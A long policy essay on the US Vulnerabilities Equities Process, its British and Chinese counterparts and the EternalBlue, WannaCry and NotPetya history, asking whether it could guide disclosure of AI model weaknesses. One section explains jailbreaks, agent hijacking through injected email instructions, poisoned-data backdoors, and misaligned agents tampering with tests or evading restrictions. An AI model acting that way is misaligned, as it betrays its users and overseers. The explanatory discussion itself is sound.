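# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a Model for Disclosing or Stockpiling AI Model Weaknesses

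## What is a vulnerability, and why would a government keep one secret?

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how the US government decides what to do with a software flaw that one of its agencies has found or bought. The government can tell the software's maker, so that the company can fix the flaw, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying and cyber operations. The government designed the process for products such as operating systems and web browsers. Artificial intelligence (AI) models have rather different weaknesses, and a state might want to exploit them in a rival's model as much as it wants them fixed in its own. Whether the VEP could guide such decisions depends on how closely an AI weakness resembles a software flaw.

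### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid. The typical vulnerability is a programming mistake, but *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn et al., 2023) uses a broader definition from an industry guide, which also includes bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps secure American ones, found such a mistake in Microsoft Windows. Windows uses digital certificates, which work like identity papers, to check that a website or program comes from the organisation it names. According to NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020), the fault lay in how Windows 10 and two server versions validated those certificates. An attacker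 could forge a certificate so that Windows would treat malicious code as a trusted company's program.

An intelligence service could have made good use of this flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, warned in *Mitigate Windows Vulnerabilities from January 2020 Patch Tuesday* (2020) that an attacker could decrypt or alter a user's traffic without triggering a browser warning. The NSA nevertheless put the flaw through the VEP and told Microsoft. ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020) reported that it was unclear when the agency had found the flaw or how long the deliberation took. An official said the disclosure was a way to build trust with industry, according to Nextgov's *CISA Says Agencies Have 10 Days to Patch NSA-Spotted Microsoft Vulnerability* (2020).

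Microsoft released a patch, the replacement code that removes the fault, on 14 January 2020. It had seen no attacks that used the flaw. But a skilled reader can work backwards from a patch to the original mistake and write an exploit, meaning code or an action that makes use of a flaw. Researchers did so in less than 24 hours, and at least two exploits were public by the time of WaterISAC's *CISA Strongly Recommends Microsoft Users Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in Windows CryptoAPI* (2020), an alert for water utilities. CISA gave civilian federal agencies ten business days to install the patch, but it could only urge everyone else to install it quickly. Unpatched machines were now in more danger than before the patch was released.

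Security specialists call this route coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, describes it in the *CERT Guide to CVD* as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the people who need it, and making both the flaws and their remedies public. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by the center's staff, divides the work into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The vendor writes the fix, but only the people who run the software can install it. Disclosers normally wait for a fix before publicising a flaw, because users can do little to protect themselves without one, while attackers can start working on ways to exploit the flaw.

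An exploitable flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about is called a zero-day, because the vendor has had zero days to fix it. No patch exists, so even an owner who installs every update has little protection, and this makes zero-days expensive. An exploit for an unknown browser flaw can cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. The paper also cites RAND Corporation research that puts the average useful life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years after its private discovery.

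### Why one agency wants both outcomes

For most of the history of codebreaking, attacking an enemy's communications did not weaken one's own. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* illustrates this with two cipher machines from the Second World War, Germany's Enigma and the United States' SIGABA. The Allies could break Enigma while keeping SIGABA secure. That separation has mostly disappeared. A foreign army may run Windows, as does much of the US government, so an agency that leaves a Windows flaw unfixed in order to attack that army also leaves its own side exposed.

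NSA (2026) describes the agency's work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so a zero-day in common software is both an opportunity and a hazard for the agency. If it writes an exploit, it may gain intelligence or even the means of sabotage. Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least five zero-days by Buchanan's count. If the agency tells the vendor, it protects American users and perhaps earns some diplomatic credit. It can also still exploit the flaw after the patch comes out, against targets who are slow to update.

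How much disclosure helps depends on how many flaws there are. In his 2014 essay *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Schneier reasoned that if flaws are scarce, each fix removes one that somebody could have used in an attack. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different flaws, so fixing those the United States finds won't much hinder China. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, which would seem to be a reason to keep them secret, but he still favoured disclosing nearly all of them because different people tend to find the same flaw at around the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Schneier added that the United States has more to lose from an open flaw because it has more wealth and infrastructure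 online than its rivals.

Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some flaws to vendors because they were so dangerous. For the rest, it had a rule of thumb called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Under this approach, the United States tries to close off forms of attack that others could use and keep those that only it can use.

Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, explained NOBUS ("nobody but us") with a flaw that weakens encryption but still takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. He saw no ethical or legal duty to patch such a flaw. Buchanan describes a possible example. Many encrypted connections depend on a large prime number, and much of the world's software reuses the same few primes for convenience. By one estimate, a machine costing several hundred million dollars could crack one such prime a year, and cracking the first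 would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks. It is not publicly known whether the NSA ever built such a machine. To qualify as NOBUS, a flaw must remain hard for rivals to exploit even after they learn of it.

Most software flaws have no such obstacle. Exploiting the Windows certificate flaw did not require acres of hardware, and the NSA itself expected capable attackers to understand it very quickly. To keep such a flaw secret on NOBUS grounds, an agency has to assume that nobody else will find it and that nobody will steal or leak it for as long as the agency wants to use it. Buchanan asked how one can determine that another country cannot develop the same method. He thought the approach was already under serious strain as adversaries grew more skilled.

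AI has made the forecast even harder. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a measurable change in the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws, and Ofonagoro's *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) argues that governments could have fewer exploits as a result. The NSA appears to be using AI for both defence and offence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, to around 40 organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using it, while others with access mainly searched their own systems for flaws. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* describes early trials that impressed the agency, but leaves open whether it had used the model offensively.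 Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* later relayed a report that it had.

### What a trained model is

In all of this, AI is a tool for finding flaws in ordinary software. An AI model can also have flaws itself, and understanding how requires a rough idea of what a model consists of.

Programmers write conventional software line by line, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training on data. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, describes a model as a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, which can number from a handful to hundreds of billions. During training, a program adjusts the parameters until they match patterns in the data. The program cannot distinguish patterns the developer wants from those the developer would rather leave out, so the model picks up both. When such a model goes wrong, there is often no faulty line of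 code to correct, so it can't be repaired in the same way as Windows.

A model is usually part of a larger system that includes sensors, ordinary software and perhaps a human supervisor. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The car may stop anyway if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic. A weakness in the model may not be a weakness in the system, so anyone assessing how much harm a flaw could do has to look at both.

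It also matters who holds the parameters. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users send it text or images over a network and receive the output, but not the model. The developer can watch for abuse, block a customer, or replace the model for everybody at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, also called weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is an open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has assessed it, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records under the body's newer name. Z.ai can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

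An attacker who has downloaded a model can experiment on it in private for as long as he likes. To attack a hosted model, he has to send his attempts to the developer's machines, where somebody may notice. Hosting gives only partial protection, however. Lohn writes that an attacker who records enough of a hosted model's inputs and outputs can build a close imitation of it, and then look for weaknesses in the imitation.

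### Five kinds of AI weakness

An AI model weakness is any property of a trained model that lets someone make it fail or behave against its developer's or user's intent. The oldest well-studied kind is the adversarial example, an input altered to make the model err. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown University. A common image-recognition model labelled the original a castle, with 85.8 percent confidence. After Lohn made changes too small for the human eye to notice, the same model labelled it a triceratops, with 99.9 percent confidence. Such attacks also work outside the laboratory. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent demonstrated one that made a Tesla veer while driving.

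A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A chatbot might refuse to help with a weapon when asked outright, for example, but help once the user rewords the request. The user is the attacker in that case, but becomes the victim when an outsider hijacks an agent, a model that can act on its own by sending email or running programs. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's messages, and one of them says to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, the stranger has taken control of it without breaking into the user's computer.

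A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and knows how to trigger. One way to plant it is to tamper with the training data. Lohn imagines a manufacturer whose automatic ordering system learns from past monthly demand what to send where. An adversary corrupts the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the system sends Syria only half its usual tank oil the following month. Nobody reviewing the data would think to look for that pattern. To cause the shortage, the adversary need only get extra screws sent to Kazakhstan.

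Misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, does not require an attacker. A model trained to write programs that pass tests might learn to tamper with the tests. The NSA's October 2026 guidance concerns "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions outside the user's intent, such as getting around restrictions or moving sensitive data. Either misalignment or a hijacking could cause such an incident, and the agent's behaviour alone may not reveal which it was.

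The boundaries of these categories are unclear. Musser and colleagues point out that a person who wears sunglasses to confuse a face-recognition system has, in a sense, altered its input, and it is hard to say whether that counts as an attack or as ordinary behavior. Officials would need to settle such questions to decide what to report to a vendor.

### Findings that serve either side

Two branches of research produce much of the relevant knowledge. Robustness researchers test how well a model handles unusual or hostile inputs and look for ways to make it handle them better. Their findings tend to be measurements, such as how often a certain class of altered image fools a model and how far a change in training lowers that rate. Interpretability researchers study which patterns of activity inside a model underlie which behaviour. They might identify the internal signal on which a model's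 refusals depend, or find signs of a hidden trigger.

A developer who learns which inputs fool a model can train it against them, but an enemy can use the same inputs to attack it. Knowing what a model's refusals depend on could likewise help its developer strengthen them or help someone with a copy of the parameters remove them. Lohn thought that the United States could use attacks on machine learning effectively against an adversary's systems, and might even discourage the adversary from fielding some AI weapons. But he also judged that the benefits often do not outweigh the drawbacks, including the risk of alienating the researchers who build the technology.

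Weaknesses in AI models pose a less familiar version of the NSA's old problem with Windows. An agency that discovers how to make a rival's model fail may also have learned something that domestic developers need to know to fix their own. Should the agency tell them, and who should decide?

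## How does the US government decide whether to disclose or keep a flaw?

A board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides whether to disclose or keep a software flaw, under rules the White House published in November 2017. Agencies had already worked under an earlier, mostly secret version for seven years.

### A secret policy becomes public

The process grew out of a cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in 2008. The directive led to a plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American information systems, and the planners saw that agencies would have to coordinate before anyone acted on a newly found flaw. Several agencies had their own procedures, but no common procedure existed until a policy took effect on 16 February 2010.

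That policy set up the Equities Review Board (ERB). An equity is an agency's stake in a flaw, whether it wants to use the flaw or to protect people from it. Technical experts from the agencies with a stake tried to agree on a recommendation, which the board would ideally ratify. If the board's members could not agree, they decided by majority vote. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protected American systems, served as secretariat.

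Outsiders knew very little about this process until April 2014, when Heartbleed became public and a news report alleged that the NSA had long known about it. The White House denied this, and Michael Daniel, the president's cybersecurity coordinator, then published a statement describing in general terms how the government made such choices and saying that disclosure was usually in the national interest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the policy and in 2015 obtained a redacted copy, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015). The redactions covered the deadline for discussions, the name of the body that heard appeals, and most of an annex on the agencies' interests. The passage on defenders, who might want to warn industry and allies, was still readable.

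The Trump administration published a full unclassified charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process on 15 November 2017. By then the government had lost control of some of its hacking tools, including EternalBlue, and outsiders had used them in large attacks. The Washington Times (2017) linked the publication to growing concern over these losses.

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) replaced the 2010 policy. It put the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, in charge of the process so that no single agency would lead it. It also put in writing a preference for disclosing the flaws the government discovers, unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using a flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

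### Who sits on the board

The charter names ten members:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Central Intelligence Agency
- the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce

Several of these bring in smaller bodies with quite different interests. Justice includes the FBI, which may want a flaw to collect evidence, and Homeland Security includes both the Secret Service and the centre that warned companies about cyberattacks. Defense includes US Cyber Command and the NSA, whose eavesdroppers and defenders both take part. Other agencies can join for a particular flaw if they show they have a stake in it.

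The NSA as a whole is now also the secretariat. It notifies the members, arranges discussions, keeps the records and writes an annual report, all of which it must do in a "neutral and independent" way. So the NSA can submit a flaw, argue for keeping it and maintain the official record of the argument. But it does not have the final say. A VEP Director at the NSC oversees the process, a role the charter gave to the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* noted that the administration soon abolished the coordinator's post.

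### From submission to decision

A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government found it after 16 February 2010, although agencies may submit older ones. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. An agency therefore doesn't have to submit a flaw that the vendor knows about but has not yet fixed.

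The agency that holds a qualifying flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or retain the flaw ("disseminate" or "restrict" in the charter). The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day of acknowledging the submission. Any agency that claims an equity then has five business days to accept the recommendation or object. If one objects, experts from the submitting agency have seven business days to discuss the objection with the objecting agencies and the secretariat.

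The board ratifies whatever the agencies agree on. If they still disagree, it receives a set of options, and its members vote if they can't reach consensus. The 2010 policy specified a majority vote, but the charter gives no margin. The result is preliminary, because an agency with an equity has five business days to contest it. If an agency contests it, the dispute goes through the NSC's usual process for settling disagreements between departments, and nobody tells the vendor anything in the meantime. Once a decision to disclose is final, the submitting agency informs the vendor, within seven business days when possible.

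Suppose that an agency wants to keep a flaw, another objects, and the secretariat acknowledges the submission on Monday 1 March 2027. Suppose too that the board, which meets monthly, does so on the third Wednesday, and that an appeal takes two weeks. If each limit runs from the end of the step before it, the latest dates are these:

| Step | Limit in the charter | Latest date | Business days so far |
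|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat notifies agencies | 1 business day | 2 March | 1 |
| Agencies claim equities, agree or object | 5 business days | 9 March | 6 |
| Experts try to settle the dispute | 7 business days | 18 March | 13 |
| Board votes to disclose | Next monthly meeting | 21 April | 37 |
| Losing agency contests the vote | 5 business days | 28 April | 42 |
| NSC process settles the appeal | None (two weeks assumed) | 12 May | 52 |
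| Submitting agency tells the vendor | 7 business days, when possible | 21 May | 59 |

The vendor hears of the flaw almost twelve weeks after the submission, and still has to write a patch. Much of the delay arises because the experts finished one day after the board's March meeting. If the board had met on 18 March and nobody had appealed, the vendor would have heard by 5 April, 25 business days after the submission. The board can meet early if the need is urgent, and the charter provides for a shorter timeline when the agencies agree.

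Some steps have no fixed time limit, so their length is the least certain. An agency must submit a flaw "as soon as is practicable", which could mean a day or much longer, and the NSC has no deadline for settling an appeal.

A decision to retain a flaw is supposed to be temporary. The board reviews each retained flaw every year until the government discloses it, the public learns of it or something else removes the danger. If an agency discovers that someone is exploiting a retained flaw, it must report this immediately, and discussions begin no later than the next business day. After disclosure, the agency that told the vendor must check how the vendor responds, and the government may take other protective steps if the vendor ignores the flaw or moves too slowly.

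### What the board weighs

Annex B of the charter lists questions for the board under four headings: defensive, operational, commercial and international. It does not weight them, so two members could answer every question the same way and still vote differently.

The largest group of questions is about defense. They cover how widely the product is used, how much people rely on its security, what access an attacker would need and how much damage an attack could do. The board must also estimate how likely attackers are to "discover or acquire knowledge of" the flaw, whether by finding it independently (rediscovery) or through theft or leaks.

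Another defensive question is whether enough people will install the patch to make up for what it teaches attackers. The board is therefore supposed to estimate what share of vulnerable systems will remain unpatched for more than a year, or forever. A high share weakens the case for disclosure, since fewer people benefit. But it also means an intelligence agency loses less by disclosing, since it can go on exploiting the unpatched machines.

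On the operational side, the board considers what a flaw has already contributed to intelligence, cyber operations or criminal investigations, and what it might contribute later. It also considers whether the flaw is especially useful against priority targets, and whether disclosing it would expose a source or method. Perhaps the most telling question is whether the government has another way to get the same benefit. An agency with three ways into a system loses little by disclosing one, so the value of a flaw depends on what other access the agency has.

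The only question under the commercial heading is how relations with industry would be affected if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The only question under the international heading is the same one about relations with other countries. The harm an attack might do to businesses belongs under the defensive heading.

Most of the defensive considerations favoured telling Microsoft about the Windows certificate flaw that the NSA disclosed in 2020. Outsiders do not know how much operational value the agency saw in it.

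### Between disclosure and secrecy

Under the charter, the choice "is not always a binary determination", and the government has four intermediate options. It can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, for instance by advising power companies to switch off a feature. It can keep the flaw secret but limit its own use of it. It can warn other parts of the US government and its allies at a classified level, or it can inform the vendor indirectly. These options reduce the harm from secrecy, but each has a drawback. For example, a warning to switch off a feature gives a careful reader some idea of where to look for the flaw.

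Some flaws never reach the board. The charter lets agencies exclude categories of flaws that involve agreements with partners or sensitive operations, which the classified Annex C describes. An agency that uses an exception records the flaw internally and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded. A partner may be a foreign government or a private company, and the restriction may come from a non-disclosure agreement. A company that sells the government a flaw could therefore make secrecy a condition of the sale. The public cannot tell how often this happens because the categories and counts are secret.

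Other exclusions are more routine. Flaws found through security research or while responding to an attack can skip the board if the agency plans to disclose them quickly. The process also leaves out badly configured devices, the misuse of features that work as designed, the misuse of engineering tools, and products that never had security features. If a flaw is in cryptography or government-built equipment that the NSA has certified, the NSA takes charge of it and submits it.

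### The British process

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its own Equities Process on 29 November 2018 and acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from an independent watchdog, describes the three bodies involved in the process. The Equities Technical Panel consists of experts from the intelligence agencies. The Equity Board sits above it, brings in other departments as required, and normally has a chair from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive part of GCHQ. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive handles cases that the board escalates. The chief executive can escalate exceptional cases to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary.

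The British also start from the view that disclosure is in the national interest. GCHQ needs "a clear and overriding national security benefit" to keep a flaw, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* that a flaw might also be kept because disclosing it could make a product's users less safe.

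According to SecurityWeek, the main difference between Britain and the United States is who holds the central role. In Britain the head of a defensive body has the final word, while in the United States the NSA runs the secretariat. The magazine took this as a sign that the US government cares more about foreign intelligence. This seems to me too strong a reading of the charter's text, because the American secretariat organises the decision but does not make it.

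 The NCSC is itself part of GCHQ, so the British arrangement does not separate defenders from spies either.

Britain's process has an outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which the US charter lacks. IPCO's inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and sat in on a meeting of the Equity Board, although SecurityWeek had doubted that IPCO could play any active part because the law forbids it to jeopardise intelligence operations. IPCO found that decisions about individual flaws were careful and evidence-based, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022* judged the process effective and asked how it covered flaws that other British authorities find or buy. IPCO's oversight was voluntary until December 2022, when it gained a legal basis.

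The public rarely sees a British decision, but an exception came in 2019, when the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of older Windows machines remotely. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, set out three possible histories. GCHQ may have found the flaw and disclosed it immediately, used it until an adversary learned of it, or caught an adversary using it. Weaver thought all three would reflect well on GCHQ, but only the first would show a process that gives up a powerful weapon while only GCHQ has it.

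### China's 48-hour rule

The American and British processes cover flaws that reach the government, while China requires private companies to hand over the flaws they know about. China's internet regulator, industry ministry and police ministry issued the rule on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September, according to Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that vendors must notify the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology of flaws within two days. Each report identifies the product and version and describes the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still lists the two-day requirement.

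Accounts differ on what independent researchers in China must do. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says anyone there who finds a flaw must report it to the government. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) write that once a researcher tells the product's owner about a flaw, the owner has 48 hours to report it. Researchers may not publish the flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the owner and the ministry. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes a ban on disclosure to foreign entities, but Vumetric's summary includes an exception for the product's manufacturer, so a researcher in Shanghai can still tell an American company about a flaw in its product.

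The main worry abroad is what happens to the reports afterwards. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares them with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team. The emergency team runs a database whose partners include a company with ties to military hacking and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The intelligence service also has a separate database, to which 151 cybersecurity companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Those flaws come through partnerships rather than the 2021 rule, so the figures do not measure what the rule collects.

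This evidence establishes that Chinese intelligence can access the reports, but the evidence that it uses them is less direct. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect, and called the rule a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that fears of stockpiling had probably come true, but Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states more firmly that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government.

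The rule also complicates disclosure by the US government. According to Cary and Del Rosso, it applies to companies that do business in China and covers flaws in their own products. If the NSA tells such a company about a flaw, the company may have to inform the Chinese ministry within 48 hours, probably long before a patch is ready. Annex B, which dates from 2017, has no question about this, but the board could consider it when estimating how likely attackers are to learn of the flaw.

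## What happened when the NSA lost control of EternalBlue?

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code, and within eleven weeks attackers had used it in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) notes that the US government has never officially acknowledged its role. Outsiders know the NSA's side mostly from anonymous officials and the leaked code.

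### More than five years of use

The flaw let an attacker run code on another Windows machine over the network, without a password or a click from the user. Someone who had broken into one computer in an office could then move on to the rest. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* relays the history of the tool that former NSA employees gave the Washington Post. Early versions crashed so many targets that staff called the tool EternalBlueScreen, after the blue screen Windows shows when it fails. At that time, the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

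The NSA made EternalBlue more stable over a few years. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. One employee said that if a target noticed the exploit and used it against the United States, the whole Department of Defense would be vulnerable.

It is not publicly known whether this discussion reached the Equities Review Board. The dates imply that the NSA had the flaw by about early 2012, so the 2010 policy probably covered it. But according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the agency largely made its own decisions until the Obama White House revived the process in January 2014. A yearly review of retained flaws, like the one in the 2017 charter, could have led officials to reconsider disclosure several times before the leak.

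### From the first leak to the patch

The Shadow Brokers first appeared on 13 August 2016, when they put 300 megabytes of NSA code online. In *New Leaks Prove It*, Schneier (2016) thought the NSA's own network was probably intact and the code came from a "staging server" that held the agency's tools. Fortune (2016) reported that investigators presumed a link to the Russian government but had not established one. They suspected a link partly because the group had published the tools, whereas criminals would be expected to sell them at once.

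EternalBlue was not in this first batch, but the release set off a "robust discussion" in the Obama administration, a former senior official told the Post. The exploits had lost much of their intelligence value by then, and the administration decided that the NSA would alert the affected vendors.

The date Microsoft learned of the EternalBlue flaw is not public. On 7 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised an auction of more tools, including DoublePulsar, a backdoor that EternalBlue installs on a victim's machine. In February Microsoft cancelled its monthly patch release for the first time. It fixed the flaw on 14 March and, unusually, did not say who had reported it.

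The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue 31 days later, on 14 April. Microsoft said at the time that nobody except reporters had contacted it about the leaked material, and the national security blog emptywheel (2017) complained that the NSA had had at least 96 days to warn the company. The Post's later reporting indicates that the agency did warn Microsoft. Both accounts could be true if the NSA reported the flaw without mentioning the theft. The outcome looked rather good at first, and the day after the leak *Microsoft’s Quiet Patching of Shadow Brokers’ NSA Hacks Signals Policy Win* (Hackett, 2017) treated the early fix as a success.

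### WannaCry

WannaCry struck on Friday 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch. It was ransomware, malicious code that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them, and it used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry had affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The Washington Times reported more than 150 countries, and SC Magazine more than 300,000 computers. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the code, which stopped it locking further devices. Several governments later blamed North Korea.

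In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. Most of the other disrupted trusts had shut down their own systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at around 19,494. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer, and five hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

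The National Audit Office gave no figure for the cost because the NHS had not calculated one. A year later, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated the cost at £92 million, with £19 million from lost care and £73 million from IT work, nearly all of which was done after the attack. Because nobody had collected the data at the time, the department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of care for one week, and it called the result approximate.

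### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but seems to have been meant to destroy data. According to the technology company blog Smarter MSP, the attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. Once inside a network, it spread using EternalBlue and passwords stolen from the memory of infected computers. The security company ESET placed 80 percent of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million.

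The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that Russian military intelligence officers carried out the attack and puts the combined losses of three of its victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, could not use its most important computer systems for about a week.

NotPetya's worldwide damage is usually put at $10 billion. The Loop, a political science blog, attributes that figure to the US government, while CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives it as the top of the range. The Irregular Warfare Initiative counted $4.9 billion in losses that companies had reported publicly, so about half of the usual figure is inferred. But a tally of direct victims leaves out businesses that suffered because a supplier went down. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva,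 2020) found that the disruption spread to the victims' customers and made the total fall in profits four times as large as the initial one.

The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but The Loop ranks several outbreaks from 2003 and 2004 far above it in cost.

### A Chinese group had related tools first

Another government's hackers may have been using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. According to *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, the espionage group of that name used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. This was more than four months before the first Shadow Brokers release and over a year before the leak of EternalBlue. Researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to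 SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

Symantec did not report finding EternalBlue itself in these attacks. Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with a tool it had built itself, which combined two Windows flaws. The NSA's EternalRomance and EternalSynergy exploits used one of these flaws, which Microsoft fixed in March 2017. Buckeye apparently found the other on its own, and Microsoft did not fix it until March 2019.

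How Buckeye got the NSA's tools is unknown. Symantec favored the explanation that the group recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from that. Buckeye never used the NSA's software for managing the tools, which suggests that it had only a few of them. Buckeye could also have got the tools from a poorly secured server or a disloyal insider, but Symantec thought the technical evidence supported those explanations less well. Check Point Research later found strong evidence that a different Chinese group, APT31, had the actual files of another NSA exploit, which are harder to get by watching traffic.

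These findings weaken the NOBUS assumption. In July 2017, *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (Schneier, 2017) had listed eight Windows flaws in the April leak. Microsoft had fixed three by the time of the presumed theft, and it fixed a fourth in 2014 after someone used it in an attack. The other four, including the one EternalBlue exploited, stayed unpatched until the NSA reported them, and Schneier concluded that nobody else had discovered them.

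Symantec's evidence shows that Chinese hackers had at least one of those four by 2016. If Buckeye copied it from an NSA attack, Schneier was still right that nobody had found it independently. But the United States was no longer the only country that knew about the flaw, probably because the NSA had used it. An exploit has to reach the target's computer to work, so each use gives a watchful target a chance to capture it. EternalBlue and its relatives needed no special hardware, so a rival who captured one could use it.

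### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

Anyone who had installed Microsoft's March patch before WannaCry arrived was safe from EternalBlue. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available, and the body responsible for NHS technology had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April. By the evening of 14 May, two days into the emergency, only 44 percent of family doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches.

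If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw straight after the August 2016 leak, and Microsoft had needed two months to fix it, owners would have had about seven months to install the patch before WannaCry instead of two. More of them would surely have installed it, but it is hard to say how many, because some machines were difficult to update even with more time. Hospitals, for example, could not patch their own MRI scanners, since the manufacturers controlled the software.

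Disclosure in 2012 would have made a much larger difference. Microsoft still supported Windows XP then, so even computers running XP could have received a fix. By May 2017, XP ran on about 5 percent of NHS equipment and no longer got updates, and Microsoft released a fix for it only after WannaCry had struck. Many of the other computers in use by 2017 would have had the fix from the day their owners bought them. The April leak included exploits for three flaws that Microsoft had fixed years earlier, but the makers of WannaCry chose EternalBlue, perhaps because more computers were still vulnerable to it.

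An early patch would have been risky too, because attackers could have studied it to find the flaw. But the NSA took years to make EternalBlue reliable, so criminals who started from a patch in 2012 would probably have built something much cruder than the finished tool the Shadow Brokers published.

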